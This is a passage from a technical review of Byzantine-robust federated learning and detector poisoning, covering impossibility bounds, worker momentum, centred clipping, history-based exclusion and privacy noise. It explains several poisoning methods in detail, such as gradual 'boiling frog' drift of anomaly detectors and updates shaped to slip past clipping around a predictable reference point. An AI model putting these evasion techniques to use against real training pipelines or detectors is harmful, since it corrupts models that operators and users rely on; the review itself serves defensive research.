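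In the all-honest case, participants usually report $\mu x$, but in every round each has a 1% chance of drawing unusual data and reporting $\mu x - 10$. These rare reports are genuine and belong in the average, which is $\mu x - 0.1$, so the best value of $x$ is $0.1/\mu$.

In the infiltrated case, 940 honest participants always report exactly $\mu x$, so the best value is 0. The 60 Byzantine participants imitate the rare reports from the all-honest case. In each round they draw a number from the distribution of how many rare reports that case produces, about ten on average, and that many of them report $\mu x - 10$. The others report $\mu x$.

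Either way, the server receives about ten odd reports and 990 ordinary ones. It should follow the odd reports in the all-honest case and ignore them in the infiltrated case, but the reports carry no names, so it cannot tell which case it is in. The best values for the two cases are $0.1/\mu$ apart, which is 1 for $\mu = 0.1$ and 10 for $\mu = 0.01$. Wherever the model ends up, it is wrong by at least half that distance in one of the two cases. In terms of loss, Karimireddy and colleagues put the gap at $\delta\sigma^2/6\mu$.

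If reports carried participants' names, the server could soon tell an infiltrated group from an honest one. After 100 rounds, it would have received about 1,000 unusual reports. If everyone were honest, these would be spread across the whole group, about one per participant, whereas in an infiltrated group they would all come from the same 60 participants, about 17 each.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe this result in stronger terms than the theorem supports. They write in their abstract that attackers who coordinate over time eventually cause "divergence", which suggests a model that moves ever further away. They prove that, for any fixed $\mu$, the error has a floor that more training cannot remove. The model may settle at the wrong point, as it does in the resting-point calculation. The floor rises without limit only as $\mu$ shrinks towards zero. They also write that the error remains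 after infinite time, but with a fixed number of participants the condition on $\delta n$ eventually fails. For 60 Byzantine participants that takes about 1.2 million rounds, so the gap has little practical importance. The theorem guarantees one bad problem for each algorithm, so it does not establish how the algorithm performs on any particular task.

The noise in the proof also differs from the noise that hides a within-variance attack. The odd reports lie ten standard deviations from the rest, and they escape suspicion because honest participants occasionally send such values too. This allows a bigger push, which at a 6% share is 0.1σ a round, compared with 0.06σ for colluders who each shift by σ. The ratio between the two grows as the share shrinks, because the first push is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$ and the second to $\delta$. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust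 Learning*, note a similar difference for algorithms that do use history. They find that if the noise can never exceed a fixed limit, the part of the error caused by Byzantine participants can shrink in proportion to $\delta$ instead of $\sqrt{\delta}$. The size of the floor therefore depends on how extreme honest noise can be.

### What a record of names depends on

The theorem assumes that the Byzantine participants never change and that all honest data come from the same distribution. Both assumptions make the server's job easier, so the bound still holds without them. But a server can escape the bound by keeping records only if both assumptions hold and it knows who sent each update.

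A participant's record of past updates can be misleading if honest participants differ in lasting ways. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 participants speak a regional dialect. They would send unusual updates round after round, just like the 60 infiltrators, and a server that judged them by their records would exclude people the model is supposed to serve.

It is hard to track who sent each update. If each phone takes part only about once every 10,000 rounds, as in the earlier example, a record of the last 100 rounds contains at most one update from almost any phone. Many operators also want secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so there are no individual updates to record. An attacker with many fake accounts can also abandon each one before its record looks suspicious. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance,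 perhaps with some form of identification, but this would be hard to enforce in a free app.

If the Byzantine participants can change every round, even a perfect record can't help the server tell the infiltrated case from the all-honest one. In the infiltrated case, the attacker could corrupt whichever participants would have drawn the unusual data in the all-honest case. The odd reports would then come from the same changing set of participants in both cases, so the server's records would be identical. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the lower bound then applies to every algorithm, with or without memory.

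### When corrupt participants change only sometimes

The set of participants a real attacker controls probably changes during training, but not every round. Malware spreads to new phones while updates remove it from others, and a faulty machine may recover. Dorfman and colleagues asked how much of this switching a training run can tolerate.

Their method makes shifts harder to hide within each round, so it needs no record of earlier rounds. If every participant averaged $N$ gradients before reporting, the noise would fall by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. A within-variance shift would have to shrink by the same factor to stay hidden, and the resting point would move closer to the honest optimum by that factor too. With $N = 100$, the resting points of 1 and 10 would become 0.1 and 1. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that removing enough of the bias this way over $T$ rounds would take batches of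 about $T$ gradients, or about $T^2$ gradients per participant in total, which is far too many.

They get nearly the same benefit with a technique called multi-level Monte Carlo. In each round, the server draws a level $J$ at random, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each participant computes $2^J$ gradients for the current model. The server then applies a robust rule, such as the median, three times: to single gradients, to averages of $2^{J-1}$ gradients, and to averages of $2^J$ gradients. It combines the three results, $g^0$, $g^{J-1}$ and $g^J$, into one step:

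$$g = g^0 + 2^J\,(g^J - g^{J-1})$$

If $2^J$ exceeds $T$, it uses $g^0$ alone. Level $J$ comes up with probability $2^{-J}$, so the factor $2^J$ cancels out on average. When the differences are added over all levels, only the result for the largest batch remains. The average step therefore has as little bias as if every participant had used a batch of at least $T/2$ gradients in every round. In a run of 1,024 rounds, each participant computes at most about 16 gradients a round on average, but individual steps are somewhat noisier.

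This method carries nothing over from earlier rounds, so the set of Byzantine participants can change every round. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because each participant must stay either honest or corrupt for a whole round and supply several gradients during it, which gives the server repeated observations within the round. Supplying several gradients in one round is much more realistic for a phone that connects once in 10,000 rounds than building up a long record.

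A change in the middle of a round is more dangerous because a single bad gradient can spoil a participant's average, and the server then multiplies the effect by $2^J$. Dorfman and colleagues add a filter that makes the server discard the correction and use $g^0$ if the two large-batch results lie further apart than noise can explain.

With the filter, there is a proven bound on the average squared gradient, which measures how far training is from settling. One part of the bound shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and the other is proportional to the share of rounds in which the attackers change midway. If about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds contain such a change, which is 100 in a run of 10,000, training converges about as fast as it would with fixed attackers. With more changes it converges more slowly, but it still converges if their share tends to zero. If the share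 stays constant, say at one round in a hundred, the bound allows a permanent error.

Dorfman and colleagues relax the assumption that attackers never change, but they need a stricter assumption about noise. Their switching result requires that no honest gradient deviate from the true one by more than a fixed amount. This rules out even noise that follows an ordinary bell curve, though they think their proof could be extended to cover it. They also assume that all participants' data come from the same distribution. Averaging more gradients from one participant doesn't remove a lasting difference between participants, and they acknowledge that their method gives weaker bounds when such differences exist.

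In a test by Dorfman and colleagues on handwritten digits, eight of 17 participants sent their gradients with the sign reversed, and a new random group of eight took over at regular intervals. The server combined the gradients with a trimmed mean. Their new method kept roughly the same accuracy whether the group changed every five rounds or never. They compared it with worker momentum, the leading defense against a fixed group of attackers, in which each participant sends a running average of its own updates. Momentum averaged over about 100 rounds failed when the group changed every 100 rounds, while momentum averaged over about ten rounds still did well when the group changed every 20. After a corrupt participant turns honest, its bad updates remain in the average, and they remain longer when the average covers more rounds.

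These experiments are weak evidence about slow drift, because reversing the sign is a crude attack and Dorfman and colleagues ran the tests without the filter that their theorem requires. In a CIFAR-10 test with few corrupt participants at a time, momentum did slightly better than their method. Their theoretical objection to momentum is more relevant. They describe an attack, designed around the momentum average, that biases every participant's average at once and needs only about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds in which the set of corrupt participants changes.

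### Detectors that retrain on their own input

Before federated learning existed, computer security researchers studied gradual drift in systems that had no participants to keep records of. An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. Normal traffic changes, so operators retrain the detector on recent traffic, which includes anything an attacker has sent.

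*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined attacks on the training data of a detector based on principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in data. An attacker who plans to flood part of a network first sends harmless junk traffic along the same route. The detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal and misses the later flood. In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker starts with very little junk and adds more each week, so that each retrained detector accepts the next increase. When trained on clean data, the detector missed about 4% of floods. After three weeks in which the volume rose by only 5% a week, the flood had an even chance of getting through.

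How quickly an attacker can move a detector depends on what the detector does with old data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this for a simple detector that stores the centre of $n$ normal examples and accepts anything within a fixed radius of it. Each accepted example then shifts the centre slightly towards itself. To get a particular malicious input outside the radius accepted, the attacker's best strategy is to send examples just inside the radius, in the direction of that input, and to place each new one further out as the centre moves.

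If the detector keeps all its data, each new example counts for less than the one before. After $i$ attack examples, the centre has moved by at most

$$D_i \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

measured in radii. If it keeps only a fixed amount of data and drops something old for each new example, every attack example counts equally, and the centre moves by

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

The table shows how many attack examples an attacker needs, according to these formulas, if the detector starts with 1,000 normal examples and the attacker supplies all the new data.

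| Distance moved | Detector keeps all data | Detector keeps the latest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |
| 10 radii | about 22 million | 10,000 |

If all past data is kept for retraining, moving the detector a long way takes an extremely large number of small pushes. But keeping all the data also stops the detector from adapting to real changes in traffic, which is the reason for retraining it. The same tradeoff applies to the learning rate of a model that learns continuously. Keeping all data is equivalent to a learning rate that falls over time, and keeping a fixed amount is equivalent to a constant one.

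The choice of which old example to drop matters less. Kloft and Laskov considered dropping the oldest one, a random one, or the current average, and the drift was linear in each case. They expected better protection from dropping the stored example nearest to the new one, since this keeps the collection varied. In simulations the drift was still linear, and with many dimensions it was faster than when the detector dropped the average. They then tried this rule on real web traffic, with 250 normal requests as the starting data and 20 types of attack. Fewer than 90 poisoned requests were enough to get any of the attacks accepted.

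Other detectors that keep all their data can drift too. In *BEBP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) repeatedly added examples that the current classifier barely accepted as normal, then retrained it without removing any data. They tested this "chronic poisoning" on six kinds of classifier and report that detection of malicious traffic fell significantly after several rounds. Their attacker needed to see the training data and the classifier's outputs, but did not need to know which learning method it used.

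So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. If it supplies only a fraction $\nu$ and the rest is normal traffic, the normal examples pull the centre back, and Kloft and Laskov find that its expected displacement never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, however long the attack lasts. This is another resting point. The attacker's examples push with a strength proportional to $\nu$, and the honest ones pull back with a strength proportional to $1-\nu$ times the distance. With 5% of the traffic, an attacker can move the centre by 0.053 radii and no further. Moving it by one radius takes half the traffic, and by three radii takes three quarters.

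This limit depends on the detector continuing to learn from normal traffic. As the centre moves, some normal examples fall outside the radius, and the detector rejects them as suspicious. They then stop pulling the centre back, which makes the next move easier. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: if the rate of false alarms exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operators restore a safe earlier state and temporarily stop the learning. The maximum expected displacement becomes

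$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

which for 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 1% is 0.063 radii, only slightly more than before. In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that they also keep the radius fixed, because a detector that learned its own radius would give attackers a second thing to manipulate. The safeguard works only if the operators can tell false alarms from real ones, and if they saved the safe state before the attack began.

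## Averaging each participant's updates over time

Honest errors vary from round to round, so a participant's steady push would stand out if the server could follow that participant over many rounds. Worker momentum achieves this by having each participant send a running average of its updates instead of the latest one. Participants keep these averages themselves, so the server doesn't need to store past updates. It can still use the median, the trimmed mean or any other rule to combine the averages.

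### How averaging separates a push from noise

In round $t$, participant $i$ computes a gradient $g_{t,i}$ and mixes it into the average it already holds:

$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_{t,i} + \beta\, m_{t-1,i}$$

The momentum coefficient β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old average the participant keeps each round. At β = 0 the participant sends its latest gradient, as before. At β = 0.9 the latest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. The average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds, which is ten at β = 0.9 and a hundred at β = 0.99.

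If the errors in different rounds are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Once the average has been running for a while, its variance is

$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2\,(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots) = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2$$

so the standard deviation of honest noise falls from σ to $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. A constant push $b$ keeps its full size, because the weights add up to 1. The push therefore stands out from the noise by

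$$\frac{b}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}}$$

standard deviations. This is the same square-root law that makes a small lean outgrow the noise in the model itself, and here it works for the defender. An average with β = 0.99 is as steady as a plain average of 199 rounds.

The third column below shows how much a push of 0.3σ stands out. The last column uses the earlier example, in which a tenth of the participants lean by one standard deviation in a direction with a curvature of 0.01. Drift stopped at a distance of 10 in that example.

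| β | Honest noise | Push of 0.3σ, in standard deviations | Where drift stops if colluders stay one standard deviation out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.071σ | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | 0.022σ | 13.4 | 0.22 |

Without momentum, nearly 40% of honest participants lie further out than a push of 0.3σ on any one parameter. That falls to about 10% at β = 0.9 and about one in 80,000 at β = 0.99. But this separation takes many rounds to build up. If everyone starts with an empty average and β = 0.99, the push stands out by 0.3 standard deviations after one round, 2.9 after 100 rounds and 4.0 after 300.

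Byzantine participants can still send a forged average that fits within the narrower spread, such as one with a push of 0.07σ at β = 0.99. As with larger batches, the drift therefore shrinks by the same factor as the noise, here about fourteen, but doesn't disappear.

If the server takes a plain average of all updates, it can also do the averaging over time and get exactly the same model as if the participants had done it. With the median, or any other rule that isn't a simple sum, the order matters. If the server takes the median of raw updates and then averages the medians over time, the honest updates still carry their full noise when the median is taken, so a full-sized push gets through. The later averaging removes the noise but keeps the push. If the participants average their own updates first, most of the noise is gone before the server takes the median.

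The impossibility result for algorithms that ignore who sent each gradient also doesn't apply to worker momentum, because worker momentum keeps a separate average for each participant. Shuffling the participants' names every round would mix one participant's gradients into another's average and change the algorithm's output.

### Clipping around the previous aggregate

Karimireddy and colleagues also wanted a new aggregation rule, because they found that the median and Krum can fail even when nobody is attacking. These rules estimate the middle of the reported values, which can differ from the mean. One of their examples is a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding more honest participants does not close that gap.

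In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers made each digit class half as common as the one before it and gave all 16 participants random samples of the same data. With the median, the model learned only the two most common classes, and its accuracy stuck at about 75%, their share of the examples. The gradients from the eight rarer classes were legitimate and useful, but the median excluded them because they were far from the middle.

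Their own rule, centred clipping, discards nothing. The server starts from a reference point $v$, measures how far each participant's average lies from it, and shortens any difference longer than a radius τ. It then adds the mean of the shortened differences to $v$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

By default, $v$ is the aggregate from the previous round. Each participant can move the result away from $v$ by at most τ/n, whatever it sends.

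Ordinary norm clipping is the special case in which the centre $v$ is zero. To see why a better centre helps, suppose honest participants mostly agree, with averages of length about 10 that differ from the previous aggregate by about 1. Norm clipping has to allow a length of 10, so an attacker can send a vector of that length in the opposite direction, about 20 away from the honest averages. Centred clipping can use a radius of 1, which keeps the same attacker's contribution within 1 of the previous aggregate.

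The server can repeat the calculation with $v_{\text{new}}$ as the next centre, which helps if the first centre was poor. In the proof, each pass multiplies the bound on the squared error left over from the starting point by 9.7δ, where δ is the Byzantine fraction. With 5% Byzantine participants, each pass roughly halves this bound. A single pass is enough for the guarantee if the starting point is already about as close to the honest mean as honest participants are to one another.

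Momentum makes the last aggregate likely to be a good starting point for estimating the next one. At β = 0.99, each honest participant's average keeps 99% of its previous value, so the honest mean changes little between rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues tested one, three and five passes on CIFAR-10 without momentum, with radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, and the final accuracy was stable throughout.

Another benefit of a single pass is that the server needs only the sum of the shortened differences, so the rule is compatible with secure aggregation. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot keep records of each participant's updates.

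### What the proofs guarantee

The guarantee for centred clipping concerns one round. If the expected squared distance between two honest vectors is at most $\rho^2$, the expected squared distance between the server's result and the honest mean is at most

$$c\,\delta\,\rho^2$$

with $c$ = 4,000, for any Byzantine fraction δ up to 10%. Taken literally, this promises very little. At 10% the permitted squared error is 400ρ², which allows the result to lie twenty times as far from the honest mean as two honest participants typically lie from each other. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the constant.

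Provably, no rule can push the error in a single round below a level proportional to $\delta\rho^2$, however many participants there are. Better filtering can therefore improve only the constant. The remaining option is to reduce $\rho^2$, which momentum does by a factor of 199 at β = 0.99.

Over a whole run of $T$ rounds, worker momentum combined with any rule that meets this kind of guarantee brings the average squared gradient down to about

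$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

if we ignore constants and smaller terms. As in the bound by Yin and colleagues, adding participants shrinks only the noise term, here $1/n$. With 10% Byzantine participants, going from 100 participants to a million lowers the bound by only about 5%. If everyone were honest, the same growth would lower it by 99%.

More rounds, however, shrink both terms. This is the main difference from algorithms that ignore names, whose error has a floor that further training can't remove. The proof still assumes that the same participants are Byzantine throughout. It also requires both the learning rate and $1-\beta$ to fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so a run four times as long needs half the learning rate and an average over twice as many rounds. This suits a training run with a planned end, but an operator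 who intends to keep updating a model indefinitely has no $T$ from which to set these values. Using a fixed β instead leaves the small drift shown in the table above.

In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) criticised centred clipping because the server has to know the variance of honest gradients in advance to choose the radius, and because its proof no longer holds once the Byzantine share reaches 1/9.7, or about 10.3%. They showed that combining momentum with any of six other rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum, gives guarantees for any Byzantine minority.

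Their condition on a rule $F$ involves no probability. Let $f$ be the number of Byzantine participants and take any group $S$ of $n-f$ vectors, with mean $\bar{x}_S$. The rule must satisfy

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\rVert \;\le\; \lambda \max_{i,j\in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

The honest participants are one such group, so the result can't be further from their mean than λ times the largest gap between any two of them. Momentum brings the honest averages closer together, which reduces both that gap and the permitted error.

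No rule can have a λ below $f/(n-f)$, which is 0.25 for 25 participants of whom five are Byzantine. The best of the six rules is minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the most tightly packed group of $n-f$ vectors. Its λ in this case is 0.5, compared with about 2.2 for the variant of Krum and 5.6 for the median. But it has to consider every possible group, and there are 53,130 of them in this case and about 17 trillion with 100 participants, ten of whom are Byzantine.

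The wider coverage also comes with a weaker bound for large systems, because the bound grows with the largest gap between two honest participants, which tends to widen as more of them join. For minimum-diameter averaging, the term that corresponds to δ in the earlier formula is proportional to $f^2/(n-f)$. If a fifth of the participants are Byzantine, this ratio is 1.25 for 25 participants and 50 for 1,000. The real error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem is most informative for small groups.

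### Tests on image models

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested worker momentum across 736 training configurations, with two attacks and six defences, and ran each one five times. Momentum raised the best accuracy in every case where an attack had lowered it by at least 20%, and it recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of those cases.

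They describe their method as increasing the variance of the updates, though momentum should reduce it, because they use the traditional form, $m_t = g_t + \beta m_{t-1}$. This form omits the factor $1-\beta$, so both signal and noise grow. At β = 0.99, a constant gradient becomes 100 times as large and the noise only about seven times, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of about fourteen, as it does in the form that includes $1-\beta$. The two forms give the same training run if the operator rescales the learning rate.

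Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants and β set to 0, 0.9 or 0.99. They compared five rules: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates), the trimmed mean, Krum and centred clipping. The attackers used four methods. The within-variance attack and inner-product manipulation hide malicious updates among honest ones. The two cruder methods were flipping bits in the updates and training on wrong labels.

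Momentum generally improved all five rules, and increasing it made training more stable. Centred clipping did best in almost every combination. With momentum, its accuracy under the two hidden attacks, which had been harder to stop than the others, came very close to that of an unattacked run. The researchers ran each experiment at least twice, which is a small number for comparing rules with similar results.

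The number of attackers in these results isn't entirely clear. The main text gives five of the 25 participants, or 11 for inner-product manipulation, while the appendix gives 11 for every attack. The appendix also reports a strength of about 1.06 standard deviations for the within-variance attack, which matches the attack's formula for 11 attackers, whereas five would give only 0.25. Either way, at least 20% of the participants were Byzantine. The guarantee for centred clipping covers only up to 10%, so the rule performed better than its proof requires.

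Farhadkhani and colleagues ran a larger set of tests, with 7,560 runs on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. With five attackers and β = 0.99, the six rules in their theorem consistently came close to the accuracy of an unattacked run. Without momentum, the within-variance attack could do serious damage. But on CIFAR-10, a rule that screens updates by length, which the theorem doesn't cover, did equally badly with and without momentum.

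Their results for centred clipping were less favourable than those of Karimireddy and colleagues. A β of 0.99 protected it against the within-variance attack but made it perform much worse against participants who trained on wrong labels, although it could do well at β = 0.9. The clipping radius may explain the disagreement. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the radius in proportion to $1-\beta$, and a radius that doesn't match the spread of the honest averages will either let too much through or clip honest contributions.

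Both teams measured overall accuracy, so they tested whether attackers could stop a model from learning. Neither tested a backdoor, which Karimireddy and colleagues treat as a separate problem. By the arithmetic above, an attacker who plants a backdoor while keeping updates within a fixed number of standard deviations could deviate about a fourteenth as far at β = 0.99 as without averaging. These experiments don't show whether that is too little for the backdoor to work.

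### An attack on the reference point

Centred clipping relies on the previous aggregate, which an attacker can roughly work out. The server sends out a new model every round, and the difference between two successive models is the aggregate multiplied by the learning rate. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) argued that this makes the rule less secure than it appears.

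They first checked whether accumulation causes the harm. They ran the within-variance attack against the trimmed mean, then ran it again with its direction reversed every other round. The reversed version was the same size and disguised in the same way, but training converged normally. This is cleaner evidence than the earlier comparison of attacks with different flipping rates, because only the direction changed.

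The weakness identified in centred clipping follows from its formula. The rule clips an update based on its distance from the reference point, regardless of direction. The hidden attacks in earlier tests aimed to stay close to the current honest mean, which differs slightly from the reference point. An attacker who stays close to the reference point can avoid clipping altogether. If the attacker's update gets through, it becomes part of the next reference point, so the point meant to restrain the attacker moves with the attack.

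Momentum makes honest updates more alike, so malicious ones are harder to hide, but it also helps the attacker by making the aggregate change slowly. The attacker can then more easily predict the reference point and keep pushing in a consistent direction. In image classification tests, the new attack lowered accuracy by up to 33%. It also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median, so switching from centred clipping to either rule wouldn't have solved the problem.

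The repair, sequential centred clipping, keeps the clipping but makes the centre harder to guess. The server divides the participants into groups and processes them one after another. Each group's reference point depends on the groups before it, so colluders can't all prepare their updates around one known centre. The computation grows with the number of participants at the same rate as for the original rule. Özfatura and colleagues report that the repair resisted their own attack and the existing ones, whether or not participants had similar data. The evidence is experimental and comes from the people who designed the attack, so an attacker who studied the new rule might still find a way round it.

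### Rare participants and slow adaptation

A running average is useful only if the gradients in it are recent. Suppose a phone takes part once every 10,000 rounds, as in the earlier example, and uses β = 0.99. Its report weights the current gradient at 1% and gives the other 99% to gradients from models that are at least 10,000 rounds old. The phone would have to take part a hundred times, over a million rounds, before the average contained much evidence about it. Worker momentum in this form is therefore close to useless for a keyboard app with millions of users.

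Even for participants who report every round, a heavily averaged update adjusts slowly when the right direction changes, whether because users' needs have changed or because the model has reached a different part of the loss surface. At β = 0.9, it takes 22 rounds for gradients computed since the change to make up 90% of the average. At β = 0.99, it takes about 230 rounds, which would be nearly seven weeks in a product that retrained every five hours. The same delay explains momentum's failures against changing attackers in the tests by Dorfman and colleagues.

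The proofs contain the same trade-off. Farhadkhani and colleagues split the error into two parts: how much the honest averages differ from one another, and how far their mean lies from the true gradient. Raising β shrinks the first part and enlarges the second, because older gradients describe a model that no longer exists. To keep the second part under control, Karimireddy and colleagues set

$$1-\beta = 8L\eta$$

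where η is the learning rate and $L$ is the largest curvature of the loss. The more slowly the model moves, the longer its old gradients stay relevant. With $L$ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives β = 0.92, an average over about twelve rounds. To reach β = 0.99, the operator would have to cut the learning rate to an eighth. Engineers can exceed the limit in practice, since proofs of this kind are cautious, but they would be relying on experiments to show that it works.

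To bring old gradients up to date, each participant can compute two gradients on the same examples, one for the current model and one for the previous model, and add most of the difference to its average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with this correction, the bound on the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds falls like $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for ordinary momentum. The correction doubles the computation and requires stricter assumptions about the noise. It also doesn't help a phone that participates once in 10,000 rounds, because that phone never received the models in between.

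*DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) avoids stale averages by having every participant update its momentum in every round, even when the server hasn't selected it to report. If the server selects a tenth of the participants each round, this takes ten times as much computation as having only those participants work. The method is therefore meant for at most a few hundred organisations that can keep a machine running throughout, such as hospitals training a shared model.

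### Momentum and privacy noise

Hospitals also have to protect their patients' records, and the usual technique, differential privacy, makes training less robust to attackers. It limits how much anyone can learn about a single record by studying the model. The trainer clips the gradient from each record and adds enough random noise to mask any one record's influence. But if every participant adds this noise to its own gradients, honest updates spread out again, and attackers can once more hide harmful updates among them, which momentum had made harder.

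DP-BREM adds the noise later, after participants have sent their averages and the server has applied centred clipping and computed the total. A rule based on averaging suits this order because one record has little effect on an average. In an example from Gu and colleagues, changing one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 by 1 moves the average by at most 0.2 but can move the median by 1, so a median would need five times as much noise to hide the change.

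Their convergence bounds show how much the order matters. Let $B$ be the number of Byzantine participants, $d$ the number of parameters, $s$ the strength of the privacy noise and ρ the spread of honest updates without it. Ignoring constants and factors that the two methods share, the bounds are proportional to

$$(\rho + \sqrt{d}\,s)\sqrt{1+B} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho\sqrt{1 + B + \sqrt{d}\,s}$$

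for noise added by each participant and noise added after clipping, respectively. In the first bound the privacy noise multiplies the damage that attackers can do, while in the second the two only add up under the square root. If ρ = 1, $\sqrt{d}\,s$ = 10 and ten participants are Byzantine, the first expression is about 36 and the second about 4.6. In tests on digits, handwritten characters and CIFAR-10, DP-BREM gave better accuracy than the alternatives at the same level of privacy, with and without attackers.

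The basic version requires the participants to trust the server, which sees their averages before it adds the noise. A second version, DP-BREM+, removes that requirement. The participants generate the noise jointly, and a cryptographic protocol checks that each contribution is properly formed and reveals only the noisy total to the server.

Privacy and robustness can still conflict even when the noise is placed well. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that privacy noise can hide harmful updates from existing defences, and that the countermeasures they tried made the model less accurate or less private. The analysis of DP-BREM also assumes that all honest participants' averages come from the same distribution. Hospitals with different patients don't meet that assumption, and averaging over more rounds makes the lasting differences between them stand out as clearly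 as an attacker's push.

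## Judging participants by their record, and the problem of honest differences

With worker momentum, a participant's history enters training only as a running average, which the server combines with the other participants' averages as it would any updates. A server can also keep a record of each participant and use it to decide whose updates to accept. But honest participants whose data differ from everyone else's can end up with records that look suspicious.

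### Adding up each participant's gradients

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, have the server add up each participant's gradients over a window of rounds:

$$B_i = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{window}} g_{k,i}$$

Each gradient is also divided by the number of participants still in training, which rescales all the sums equally. The server picks a reference participant whose sum lies within a distance $D$ of more than half of the sums, then excludes anyone whose sum lies more than $2D$ from the reference. The factor of two protects honest participants. Since they are the majority, at least one honest sum lies within $D$ of the reference. If all honest sums lie within $D$ of one another, none can be more than $2D$ from the reference.

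Over a window of $T$ rounds, summed noise again grows like $\sqrt{T}$, while a steady push grows like $T$. Suppose the server allows four standard deviations of summed noise on one parameter, which is $4\sigma\sqrt{T}$. A steady push then stays hidden only if it is smaller than $4\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ per round.

| Window (rounds) | Largest hidden push per round | Total push per window |
|---|---|---|
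| 100 | 0.4σ | 40σ |
| 1,000 | 0.13σ | 126σ |
| 10,000 | 0.04σ | 400σ |

Longer windows reduce the room for a steady push but never eliminate it. The sums restart from zero at the end of each window, so a careful attacker can push up to the limit in every window without crossing it.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten participants, four of them Byzantine. Training on honest gradients alone gave an accuracy of 91.7%. Under the within-variance attack, with a shift of 0.3σ, four defences that use no history ended with accuracies between 21% and 33%. The new method used two windows, one covering a single pass through the data and the other six passes. It caught all four attackers and reached 91.8%.

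They also designed an attack to stay under their own limit. Each attacker reversed its gradient and scaled it to 0.6 of its length. The server caught none of the attackers, and accuracy fell to 89.3%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 60% under the same attack, compared with 68% under the within-variance attack. At a scale of 0.7, the server began to catch some of the attackers, and the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 disappeared.

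The choice of limit matters a great deal, but the proof is little help in making it. With 100 participants, 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the proof's formula allows a total deviation of about 7,400 times the largest possible honest error in one round, so a participant could deviate by nearly three-quarters of that error in every round without exceeding the limit. In their experiments, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead set the limit automatically, after running the task on a participant known to be honest.

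Because the method compares whole vectors, an attacker who concentrates on a few parameters can also push them further than the table suggests. With a million parameters and noise of σ on each, the noise in the whole vector has a length of 1,000σ. An attacker limited to four standard deviations over a 10,000-round window could then push a single parameter by 40σ a round. Bulyan was meant to fix this weakness within one round. The weakness matters most for backdoors, which the experiments did not include.

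For participants with similar data, the theory is still encouraging. The number of rounds needed to bring the gradient below a chosen size is proportional to $\alpha^2 + 1/m$, where $\alpha$ is the Byzantine fraction and $m$ the number of participants. With 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine, training takes about twice as many rounds as with none, and the error can still be made as small as desired. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the proof requires a strict bound on the noise from honest participants, which excludes even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly answer this by stating that the results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large errors are sufficiently rare.

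### Permanent exclusion or a fresh start

In the basic version, exclusion is permanent, which Karimireddy and colleagues call a high-risk decision. Even rare false alarms add up over many windows. If an honest participant has a 0.1% chance of crossing the limit in each window, it has a 63% chance of being excluded within 1,000 windows. A model that never stops training would eventually lose most of its honest participants.

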